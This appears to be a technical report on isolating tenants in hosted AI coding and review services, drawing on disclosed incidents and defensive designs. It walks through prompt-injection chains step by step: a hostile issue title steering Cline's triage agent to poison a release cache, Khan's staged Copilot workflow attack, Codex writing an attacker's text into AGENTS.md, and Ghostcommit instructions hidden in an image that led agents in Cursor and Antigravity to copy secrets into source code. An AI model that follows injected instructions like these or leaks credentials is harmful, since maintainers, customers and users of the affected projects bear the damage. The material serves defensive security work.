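Many tenants install the same public packages, and a service can share a cache of these fairly safely if it downloads the packages itself and tenants can only read them. Sharing build results is riskier because they come from tenants' own code, so each tenant needs a separate build cache.

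### How one pull request exposed CodeRabbit's customers

Customers install CodeRabbit, the hosted review service, as a GitHub App, which gives it read and write access to the repositories they select. In *How We Exploited CodeRabbit*, Amiet (2025) describes how he broke into the service in January 2025 while working for Kudelski Security.

CodeRabbit runs dozens of code checkers alongside its AI model. One of them, RuboCop, checks Ruby code and takes its settings from the project under review. Those settings can name an extension, which RuboCop then loads and runs. CodeRabbit had a sandbox for such tools, but RuboCop was running outside it.

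Amiet signed up for a free trial of CodeRabbit and opened a pull request in his own private repository, with RuboCop settings that pointed to an extension he had written. RuboCop ran the extension on CodeRabbit's production server, without any action by another customer. His code could read the review service's environment variables, which included a database password, keys for Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, and the private key of CodeRabbit's GitHub App.

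The private key was the most dangerous of these secrets. A GitHub App proves its identity by signing a short statement with its key. GitHub then issues an access token for one installation, which covers the repositories that one customer has selected. Anyone with the key can request a token for any customer. Amiet says the tokens last at most ten minutes, but in his code that limit applies to the signed statement. The token's expiry wouldn't have stopped an attacker, who could use the key to request another.

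By August 2025, when Amiet published his findings, customers had installed the app over 80,000 times, and CodeRabbit claimed on its website to have a million repositories under review. He uses the larger figure in his title, but acknowledges that it probably includes projects on GitLab and other platforms, which the GitHub key couldn't access. The number of exposed GitHub repositories was therefore probably between those two figures.

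With the key, an attacker could have copied private code, added commits or replaced a project's official downloads with malware. The app had no permission to edit workflow files, so the attacker couldn't have used the most direct way to steal a project's stored secrets. Amiet tried the key on only a couple of installations. He also listed CodeRabbit's own private repositories, which he could reach because the company used its own product.

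CodeRabbit's model detected the attack and posted a comment on the pull request warning of a critical security risk, but RuboCop still ran the code.

### CodeRabbit's repair

CodeRabbit's *Our response to the January 2025 Kudelski Security vulnerability disclosure* (2025) reports that the company disabled RuboCop within an hour of the report, replaced the relevant credentials within three hours, and moved RuboCop into the sandbox within 12 hours. An audit found no other service outside the sandbox. CodeRabbit also added automatic checks that stop anyone from deploying a service outside it. These checks may be the most useful change, since the original flaw violated the company's own rules.

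According to the post's subtitle, no customer data was accessed, but the text says only that CodeRabbit found no evidence of access. If Amiet tested the key on customers' installations, he would at least have seen the names of their repositories.

CodeRabbit doesn't mention moving the signing key off the machines that run reviews. If the key is still there, another sandbox mistake could expose it again. Amiet recommends assuming that every external tool can run a stranger's code, so a service should run these tools in isolation, with no environment variables and as little network access as possible. He also reports that other vendors he contacted about flaws never replied and that their products were still vulnerable.

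### The reach of one leaked credential

The blast radius of a component is everything an attacker can reach after compromising it. Suppose a service has 10,000 tenants with five repositories each, and an attacker steals one credential from a sandbox.

| Stolen credential | Repositories exposed | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| The app's signing key | 10,000 × 5 = 50,000 | Until the service replaces the key |
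| A token for one tenant's installation | 5 | Until the token expires |
| A token for one job and one repository | 1 | Until the token expires |

The last row assumes that the attacker loses access when the job ends. If the service reuses the machine and the attacker stays on it unnoticed, they can collect the token of every later job. With $r$ jobs an hour for $T$ hours, the number of repositories exposed is at most

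$$1 + rT$$

If a service reuses one environment for ten jobs an hour, an attacker who keeps access to it for a day could expose 241 repositories, one from the first job and 240 from the jobs that follow. Starting each job in a fresh environment limits the exposure to one repository.

For the small blast radius to hold, the signing key has to stay in a separate token service, on machines that never run tenants' code. Ideally, it sits in a hardware module or managed key store that signs statements but never releases the key. A review might then work like this:

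1. GitHub notifies the control plane of a new pull request. The control plane checks that the message really came from GitHub and records the tenant and repository.
2. The control plane asks the token service for a token for this job. The token service takes the repository from the control plane's record, never from the sandbox.
3. The token service signs a statement and gets a token from GitHub that covers only that repository, with only the permissions a review needs.
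4. The control plane passes the token to the job's credential proxy.
5. When the job ends, the control plane revokes the token and destroys the sandbox.

If the sandbox could choose which repository to request a token for, an attacker could use the token service as a confused deputy and reach all 50,000 repositories without ever seeing the key. The secret that authenticates GitHub's messages must also stay out of the sandbox, because an attacker who had it could forge jobs for other tenants' repositories. The variables leaked from CodeRabbit included such a secret.

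An attacker who takes over the token service could still reach all 50,000 repositories. But the service is a small program that never runs a customer's code, so it is much easier to defend than a review server with dozens of code checkers. It can also raise an alarm if requests suddenly jump, which a service can't do when a thief uses a stolen key directly with GitHub.

### A key that leaked twice

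*How We Exploited Qodo* (Amiet, 2026) describes similar flaws in another hosted reviewer, which had over 15,000 installations. In April 2025, Amiet found that a project's settings file could make Qodo's server reveal its environment variables, including a key with full administrator rights over an Amazon cloud account. Qodo fixed the flaw the next day but didn't replace the key.

In September, Amiet reported another attack, this time through shared storage. The server downloaded different jobs' files into the same temporary folder, and a settings file in one repository could make the service load and run a program from that folder. One job could therefore run code that another had just downloaded. The attack exposed the same administrator key, which still worked about five months after the first report. Qodo fixed this flaw too and replaced the key.

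Qodo told Amiet that the key belonged to a development environment with no customer data. When he pointed out that some resources the key could reach had "prod" in their names, Qodo said the names were wrong. Whoever is right about the key, the second flaw let him run code on the production server that handled customers' repositories. In an undated notice, Qodo also confirms a code-execution flaw in its Git integration that let a researcher obtain sensitive credentials. It reports no sign that anyone exploited the flaw maliciously.

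### What Amazon's AgentCore leaves to its customers

A company can buy isolation from a cloud provider instead of building it. According to AWS's *Use isolated sessions for agents*, Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Runtime gives each user session its own microVM. By default, the microVM stops after 15 minutes without activity or eight hours in total. AWS says it then destroys the microVM and clears its memory, though files can remain if the company turns on persistent storage.

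A company that builds a coding agent on AgentCore is an AWS customer and has its own customers. AWS takes responsibility for separating its customers from each other, but the company is partly responsible for separating its own customers, and it can easily get this wrong in two ways.

The company's software supplies a session ID with each request, and AWS doesn't check which user the session belongs to. If a bug attaches one tenant's ID to another tenant's request, the request goes to the first tenant's microVM, which contains that tenant's files. The microVM's boundary can't prevent this, even when it works correctly. A similar problem can arise when the agent fetches credentials on a user's behalf. AWS's *Security best practices for AgentCore Runtime* recommends identifying the user with a signed login token, because the alternative accepts a plain user ID without verifying it.

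The service must also keep tenants' credentials separate. Each agent has an execution role that defines what it may do in the company's AWS account. AWS warns that any code in the microVM can obtain that role's credentials. If all tenants share a role that can read everyone's storage, a hostile tenant can read it too. A separate role for each tenant would prevent this.

AgentCore's starter toolkit automatically created roles with overly broad permissions. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that an agent with such a role could read or alter the memory of every other agent in the same AWS account, download their software images and start them. An attacker needed a target's memory ID, but could find it inside the downloaded image.

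If a company ran all its tenants' agents in one AWS account with these default roles, anyone who hijacked one agent could have reached every tenant's conversations. The flaw didn't let one AWS customer attack another. AWS told Unit 42 that nobody should use the roles in production and added a warning to its documentation. A warning is a fairly weak fix for a default, since people who choose an automatic setup are probably among the least likely to read about its permissions.

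Unit 42 also tested AgentCore's Code Interpreter, a tool for running code that an agent has written. AWS had described the tool's "sandbox" network mode as completely isolated, but code inside could still look up the address of any internet domain. The researchers sent data out by putting it in the domain names they looked up. AWS continued to allow the lookups and corrected its documentation. For complete isolation, it recommends a private network, where customers can also filter the lookups.

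The same tests found that AgentCore returned role credentials in response to a simple web request. An attacker might have been able to steal them without running any code, by tricking an agent's application into fetching the right internal address. Since February 2026, newly deployed agents have required an extra session token, which makes such theft harder, but a tenant who can run code in the microVM can still get the credentials.

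Unit 42 didn't report an escape from one customer's microVM into another's. This is only weak evidence that the boundary between customers holds, because the research focused on networks and permissions.

AWS has since added a second option, Instances, which it presents as a complement to microVMs. Instances runs agents on virtual servers in the customer's own account. AWS's *Runtime Instances and capacity providers* says that Instances has a different security model from microVMs. According to Classmethod, several agent runtimes can share one server. InfoQ (2026) describes an example in which specialised agents work on the same folder of code and tests. Sharing a server is convenient for one tenant's agents, but a service should be very reluctant to put unrelated tenants on the same server.

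### NVIDIA's OpenShell

OpenShell is open-source software for running agents in sandboxes on the user's own machines. NVIDIA's *Which agent sandbox lets me build a multi-tenant platform* (2026) calls it the right foundation for a service with many tenants and claims that it needs no separate infrastructure for each one. But the project's own description, in a June 2026 copy on Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software, calls it alpha software in "single-player mode", built for one developer and one environment. Multi-tenant use was still a goal.

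According to NVIDIA, the design includes a form of credential proxy, so a sandbox receives only placeholders instead of real credentials. NVIDIA's *Manage Workspaces and Access* describes workspaces, which group sandboxes, credentials and policies and hide them from people outside the workspace. A service could give each customer a workspace.

NVIDIA's sandboxes are a doubtful barrier between customers who may attack each other. *Which AI agent sandbox supports running multiple fully isolated environments* (NVIDIA, 2026) describes each sandbox as a Docker container, so sandboxes on one machine share a kernel unless the operator adds a stronger layer. They also share a gateway, which manages their credentials and policies. NVIDIA warns that a local gateway with no roles configured treats every logged-in user as an administrator of the whole platform. This is reasonable for a single developer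 but dangerous for a public service, so the operator has to configure roles before admitting a second customer. Giving each unrelated customer a separate gateway and virtual machine would be safer, but it would lose much of the simplicity that NVIDIA advertises.

| Design | What the vendor claims | What the operator has to get right | Independent evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentCore microVMs | One microVM per session, destroyed afterwards | Matching sessions to users, and narrow roles | Unit 42 found network and credential gaps but didn't establish whether the microVM boundary or memory clearing holds |
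| AgentCore Instances | Managed servers in the customer's own account | Which agents share a server | No known test |
| OpenShell | Separate policies for each sandbox, and workspaces that hide resources from other groups | User roles, a stronger boundary than containers, and protection of the gateway | No known test |

### Cross-tenant flaws disclosed in 2026

TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* reports that Check Point found a hidden channel between ChatGPT accounts. The containers that ran different users' agents could share metadata through an internal service. An attacker could use this channel to send instructions to an agent in someone else's account and get that person's data back. OpenAI has closed the channel. The attack apparently didn't require breaking out of a container, so giving each container its own kernel might not have prevented it.

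A flaw in Writer, an AI platform for businesses, let agent previews leak session tokens, which prove that a user has logged in. According to The Hacker News' *Writer AI Flaw Could Let Agent Previews Leak Session Tokens Across Tenants* (2026), an outsider could use a single link to take over a victim's account and read private chats and documents. Writer has fixed the flaw. Many coding services also show previews of what an agent has built. If a preview runs a customer's code on the same web address as the main site, that code may be able to use the viewer's login. Serving previews from an unrelated address helps prevent this.

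Customers may also be unable to tell when such an attack has happened. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the security company Varonis found a flaw in Google's Dialogflow CX, a service for building conversational agents. An attacker could overwrite code inside Google's environment, and the customer's logs recorded neither the change nor the new code, although some of the preparatory steps left traces. Varonis reported the flaw in November 2025, and Google released its first fix in April 2026. A service that runs agents on infrastructure its customers can't see therefore has to record security events itself, outside the sandbox, and show each customer the ones that concern it.

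A service can use two accounts to test whether it keeps customers separate. It leaves a unique marker in the first account's files, caches, memory and logs, then runs hostile code in the second that searches for the marker. Repeating the test after every deployment would catch many configuration mistakes. The test would probably miss a channel like the one in ChatGPT unless it also checked whether the two accounts could exchange messages through an internal service.

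## How does an outsider's influence outlast the sandbox?

Destroying a sandbox doesn't end an attack if the agent has already written something outside it that a later job or person will trust, such as a cache entry, a branch or an instruction file. The later job may start days afterwards with far more authority than the agent had, and perhaps nobody will connect it to the outsider whose text started the attack.

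### How an issue led to an unauthorised release of Cline

On 21 December 2025, the maintainers of Cline, an open-source coding agent, added a workflow in which Claude sorted new issues. In *Post-mortem*, Cline's account of what followed, Rizwan (2026) explains that any GitHub user could start the workflow by opening an issue, and that Claude could run shell commands. The issue's title went straight into Claude's prompt. The job looked fairly harmless because its repository token couldn't push code and GitHub discarded the runner after each run.

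But the triage job shared a build cache with the project's nightly release job. A build cache stores files such as downloaded packages so that later jobs don't have to download them again. On GitHub, any workflow that runs on the default branch can read and write the same cache, even if its workflow file never mentions caching. A job can't overwrite an existing entry, but GitHub deletes old entries when the cache grows too large. An attacker who controls one job can therefore fill the cache until GitHub deletes the real entries, then replace them with malicious ones. Since November 2025, GitHub has deleted the excess immediately instead of once a day, which makes this much easier.

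The nightly job restored files from that cache. It also held the tokens for publishing Cline to npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, and to two marketplaces for editor extensions. Cline's normal release job didn't use the cache, but that gave little protection because the nightly tokens could also publish normal releases.

The security researcher Adnan Khan discovered this path in late December. In *Clinejection* (adnanthekhan, 2026), he describes reporting it privately to Cline on 1 January 2026 and trying three more times to reach the company. He published on 9 February, and Cline removed the workflow within 30 minutes.

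Someone else had apparently used the flaw by then. Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, reconstructed the attack from public archives of GitHub activity. An account whose name resembled that of GitHub's automation service opened a hostile issue on 28 January, then closed it about five minutes later and retitled it "user error". The attacker had probably copied the text from a public repository where Khan was testing the flaw.

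After Khan's post, Cline began replacing its publishing tokens, but it deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active. The management page the team checked showed no active tokens. On 10 February, Khan passed on an anonymous message from someone who claimed to hold working credentials, and Cline replied the next day that it had replaced everything. On 17 February, someone used the exposed token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool.

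Anyone who installed that version also got OpenClaw, another open-source agent. Cline released a clean version after about eight hours. By then, the runner that handled the hostile issue had been gone for almost three weeks. The damage was small because OpenClaw is legitimate software and the rest of the package matched the previous release, but an attacker could have used the same token to publish malware.

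### Which links have evidence behind them

Khan and Bargury established different parts of this chain, and Cline confirmed only some of it.

| Link | What Khan demonstrated | Evidence from the real attack |
|---|---|---|
| An issue makes the triage agent run an outsider's code | Worked in every attempt on a copy of the repository | Bargury recovered the hostile issue |
| That code replaces entries in the shared cache | Described, but not run against Cline, though he had used the technique elsewhere | Nightly jobs failed between 31 January and 3 February with a known sign of cache tampering |
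| The nightly job restores the entries and leaks its tokens | Described, but not run | The anonymous message, and the later use of the npm token |
| Someone publishes a package with a stolen token | Not attempted | Cline confirmed it |

Only the last link in the chain is certain. Rizwan explains how an attacker could have obtained the token but doesn't show how this attacker did. Khan called the triage workflow the most obvious way in but wasn't sure of it, and Bargury's discovery of the hostile issue makes it considerably more likely. Bargury dates the theft to the minute the issue appeared, which seems too early because, by his own account, the tokens leaked when a nightly job restored the cache.

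The attacker's purpose is also uncertain. Bargury thinks a bug hunter was demonstrating the flaw, because the payload was harmless and the same account had probed another company's test repository the day before.

### Separating caches and replacing tokens

The platform has to enforce the separation between trusted and untrusted jobs' caches. Giving their entries different names doesn't work, because a hostile job can write an entry under any name. On GitHub, a project can separate the caches by running the untrusted job in a different repository, which has its own cache. Cline chose a simpler fix and removed caching from every workflow that handles publishing credentials. Khan also recommends this, arguing that the integrity of a release matters more than a few minutes of build time.

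Checking the restored packages probably wouldn't have been enough, because the cache entry in the suspicious nightly runs seems to have lacked the expected packages and instead altered the job's clean-up step. A restored entry is best treated as code that runs with the job's full authority.

Khan also advises publishing nightly versions under a separate identity, so that a token stolen from the nightly job can't publish the release that most people install. Cline went further for npm and stopped using long-lived tokens. Its release workflow now proves its identity to npm through GitHub each time it publishes, so a thief has no token to use a week later. Hostile code inside the release job could probably still publish during the run, so the cache still needs protecting.

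Cline now tests whether a credential it has replaced still works, instead of relying on a management page.

Operators can look for similar paths by listing what each job reads and writes. An outsider may be able to reach a secret held by job B if they can influence job A and A can write to a place that B reads. The path can include more than two jobs. Someone who examined only Cline's triage workflow would have found little worth stealing apart from the model key.

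### A branch that starts a more privileged build

An agent's branch can also carry an outsider's influence into a build. Workflows for a pull request from a fork run without secrets, but GitHub's Copilot agent pushes to a branch inside the project's own repository, where workflows can have secrets and a token with write access. In the May 2025 preview, Copilot could also edit workflow files, and GitHub relied on requiring a person to approve any workflow run that Copilot triggered.

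Khan, in *Copilot or Coconspirator*, showed that this rule had a gap. It covered runs that Copilot started, but an outsider could start a run of a workflow that Copilot had written. His attack went through these stages:

1. An outsider files a reasonable feature request, and a maintainer reads it and assigns it to Copilot.
2. The outsider edits the issue in the few seconds before Copilot reads it, adding a request for a new workflow.
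3. Copilot commits the workflow to its branch, and the outsider restores the original issue and deletes the record of the edit.
4. The outsider opens a fork pull request aimed at Copilot's branch. This starts the new workflow with the project's secrets, and nobody has to approve it.

The last stage worked because, at the time, `pull_request_target` took the workflow file from the pull request's target branch. Within two days of Khan's report, GitHub stopped pull requests against Copilot's branches from starting this trigger. It closed the gap between assignment and reading in July 2025, and since December 2025 the trigger has used only the workflow on the default branch. Khan also reported a second way to exploit the same general behaviour, but has withheld the details. It still worked when he tested it on 2 December 2025.

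Khan contrasts Copilot with Dependabot, GitHub's service for updating a project's packages. Workflows on Dependabot's pull requests get a read-only token and a separate set of secrets, because an update may bring in hostile code. That design would have limited the damage even if an outsider had started the run. An approval rule protects the secrets only if it covers every way of starting the run and the person approving notices the problem each time.

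It is safer to build and test an agent's branch without secrets, as if it had come from a fork. Projects whose integration tests need a database or cloud account can supply credentials that work only on a test system. Approval is then an additional check on changes to workflow files. Khan expected developers to tire of approving Copilot's runs and automate the decision, and GitHub has since let administrators skip approval.

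It also helps if someone other than the requester reviews the agent's change, as GitHub already requires for Copilot. A maintainer who assigned an issue has already judged it harmless and may read the resulting change with the same assumption. A different reviewer starts from the change itself and is more likely to ask why a documentation request produced a new workflow.

### A file that one agent leaves for the next

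Some workflows run an agent twice in the same workspace, for example to investigate an issue and then write a fix. Novee Security studied OpenAI's Codex and found that files written in one run can become trusted context in the next, according to Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026). PointGuard AI's *GitHub Issues Turn AI Coding Agents Against CI/CD (CVE-2026-54316, CVE-2026-12537)* reports that in the demonstration, the first run wrote text from an attacker's issue into AGENTS.md, and the second run loaded that file as authoritative instructions.

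This has the same effect as an instruction file in an unmerged branch, except that the agent writes the file, so the outsider doesn't need to submit one. A rule that excludes files from forks would miss AGENTS.md, because by the second pass it looks like any other file the project's own job produced.

Codex runs in a sandbox by default, with a list of protected paths. Like other such lists, it can miss a file, and one stage may legitimately need to write notes for the next. Elad Meged of Novee argues that the flaws he found came from how the harness's decisions combine across stages. Letting the agent write a file and loading project instructions at startup can each be reasonable, but together they turn a stranger's text into instructions for a later stage.

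The operator can break the link by starting the second stage from a new checkout of the protected branch, in a new sandbox. If the second stage needs the first stage's findings, a script can pass them in a separate document, preferably with a fixed structure. That document should never have a name that the harness loads automatically. The findings can still contain prompt injection, so passing them this way only removes the extra trust that an instruction file receives. The second stage shouldn't have more authority than the operator would give an agent that had read the issue directly.

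### Merged guidance that acts on a later task

Loading instructions only from the protected branch fails if a maintainer has already merged hostile instructions into it. The academic ASSET Research Group demonstrated this in July 2026 with an attack called Ghostcommit. Malwarebytes' *Ghostcommit attack hides malicious AI instructions in images* (2026) describes a pull request that adds an image and an AGENTS.md file with an instruction to read the image. The attacker's instructions appear as text in the image, which a reviewer is unlikely to open and a code scanner may not read.

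Nothing happens until a developer gives an agent an ordinary, unrelated task. The agent loads AGENTS.md, reads the image, and follows what looks like a project convention by copying secrets from local files into the source code in disguised form. If the developer then publishes the code, the attacker can read the secrets.

Every check on the requester passes because a trusted developer started the run. GitHub, which ranks content by author, would also give the guidance its highest ranking because the guidance is now merged code.

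The result depended heavily on the coding tool:

| Tool | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Claude Sonnet | Wrote the secrets into the code |
| Antigravity | Claude Sonnet | Wrote the secrets into the code |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet | Refused, and said that leaking secrets was inappropriate |
| Claude Code | Every other model tested | Refused |

The same model leaked the secrets in two tools and refused in a third, so the harness evidently made a large difference. But this doesn't show that Claude Code resists hostile guidance in general. In the GitInject tests by Isbarov and colleagues, Anthropic's action followed both attacks placed in an instruction file when it ran Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude Code may have refused Ghostcommit because the request to copy secrets was blatant. A request to use a particular vulnerable library might look much more like a real convention.

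Malwarebytes recommends restricting access to secrets, inspecting non-text attachments, and watching for agents that try to read credentials. Restricting access is the most dependable, because an agent can't copy a key that isn't in its workspace. A project could also require instruction files to contain all their guidance as plain text, without directing the agent to other files. This would make some instruction files longer, but reviewers could see everything they were approving.

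A second reviewer might help less against Ghostcommit than with Copilot's branches. If each reviewer had a 20% chance of missing a hostile change and their mistakes were independent, both would miss it only 4% of the time. But if nobody opens images during code review, two reviewers will miss Ghostcommit about as often as one.

### Labelling what an agent produces

The later job in each of these attacks couldn't tell that its input had come indirectly from an outsider. A provenance label could carry that information. The simplest rule is to give everything a run writes the lowest trust level of anything the run has read:

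$$T(\text{output}) = \min_{i \in I} T(i)$$

Here $I$ is the set of all the run's inputs and $T$ is the trust level. Under this rule, a cache entry from Cline's triage job would have had the trust level of the stranger who opened the issue, so a release job that accepts only material from maintainers would have rejected it. The rule would also have marked the AGENTS.md file in the Codex demonstration as a stranger's text.

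Labels that record only the author would fail in both cases, since the recorded author is the project's own job or agent. The label has to record what the agent read, and software outside the sandbox has to attach it, or a hijacked agent could label its own output as trusted. The label also has to stay linked to the output in storage. Ordinary files and cache entries don't carry such labels, so the operator has to keep a separate record or store outputs with different trust levels in different places.

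Somebody also has to be able to raise the level, or nothing an agent wrote about a public issue could reach a release. Merging after review raises it, but Ghostcommit exploits that step, so the raised label is only as reliable as the review.

Cline's new npm packages have a related form of provenance, a signed statement called an attestation that links each package to a specific commit and workflow run. An unauthorised package published from somebody's own computer, like version 2.3.0, would lack a valid attestation, so a careful user could reject it. If an attacker instead corrupted the release job through its cache, the package would probably still get a genuine attestation with the correct commit and workflow, because an attestation identifies the job that built a package but doesn't show that everything the job used was safe.

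### What a human approval covers

Many of these controls end with a person approving something, usually a single object such as a workflow file or a command. But the run that follows may read many other files. In *When the Approved File Is Unchanged*, Hossen (2026) studies what happens when those files change after the approval.

Suppose a maintainer approves a workflow that runs Terraform, a tool that creates cloud resources from descriptions in text files. The approval system stores a digest of the workflow file, a short fingerprint that changes whenever the file does. Before the run, someone edits one of the Terraform files to give the deployed program more permissions. The workflow file still matches its digest, so the check passes and the run grants permissions that nobody approved.

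Hossen demonstrated this on local copies of two public projects. One edit let a deployed role write to a storage bucket. Another changed one line of a settings file, which lowered the number of human approvals needed for high-risk changes from one to zero. A check on the approved file detected neither edit.

He examined 5,251 commits in 20 public repositories to see how often the opportunity arises. He identified the repository files that each approved run was configured to read, which he calls its authority set. Of the 542 commits that changed a file in that set, 296 (54.6%) did not change the approved file itself. The table compares four ways to record an approval that is meant to last.

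| What the approval is tied to | Commits that would end the approval (of 5,251) | Relevant changes it would miss (of 542) |
|---|---|---|
| The text of a command | 0 | 542 |
| The approved file | 246 | 296 |
| Every file in the authority set | 542 | 0 |
| The exact commit | 5,251 | 0 |

These were ordinary commits, so the 54.6% measures how often an approval goes out of date, not how often attackers exploit it. Hossen searched for projects whose workflows rely on other files, so the share is probably lower among projects in general. One repository supplied 130 of the 296 commits, and without it the share falls to 43.6%.

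For a single run, the best solution is to approve an exact commit and run that commit. This would be far too disruptive for a standing permission, such as a rule that lets an agent run a deployment command without asking again, because each new commit would need approval. Tying the permission to the authority set instead would mean asking again after about one commit in ten.

It is hard to work out which files an approval should cover. Let $A$ be the files the run is configured to read and $S$ the files the approval covers. The approval is sound if $S \supseteq A$, and exact if $S = A$. If $S$ omits a file in $A$, an attacker can change that file without needing a new approval. Extra files in $S$ cause unnecessary approval requests.

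Coding agents aren't reliable enough to choose $S$ themselves. Hossen asked Codex and Claude Code to produce approval records for four tasks and analysed 62 records that could cover several files. Of these, 59 included every necessary file in the workspace, but only 24 exactly matched the audited set. For one Terraform deployment, 16 runs produced five different sets, two of which contained no Terraform files at all. Both had valid digests, so a checker couldn't have spotted the problem from the records alone.

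Hossen recommends that the approval system compute the digest itself and check the agent's list of files against independent evidence. That evidence could be a saved Terraform plan, which can contain the configuration it was made from, or a reviewed list that maintainers keep in the repository. The approval system can also cover whole directories, but this makes approval requests more frequent. Listing the files is hard for people too. Hossen had to correct 12 of the 30 sets he audited and exclude another ten, including seven he couldn't complete.

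Even an exact record guarantees only that the files haven't changed since the approval. It can't show that the person read all 43 of them or opened the image that one of them mentions. Hossen's method also covers only files in the repository. If Cline's maintainers had approved each nightly release by its exact commit, the check would still have passed, because the hostile files were in the cache.
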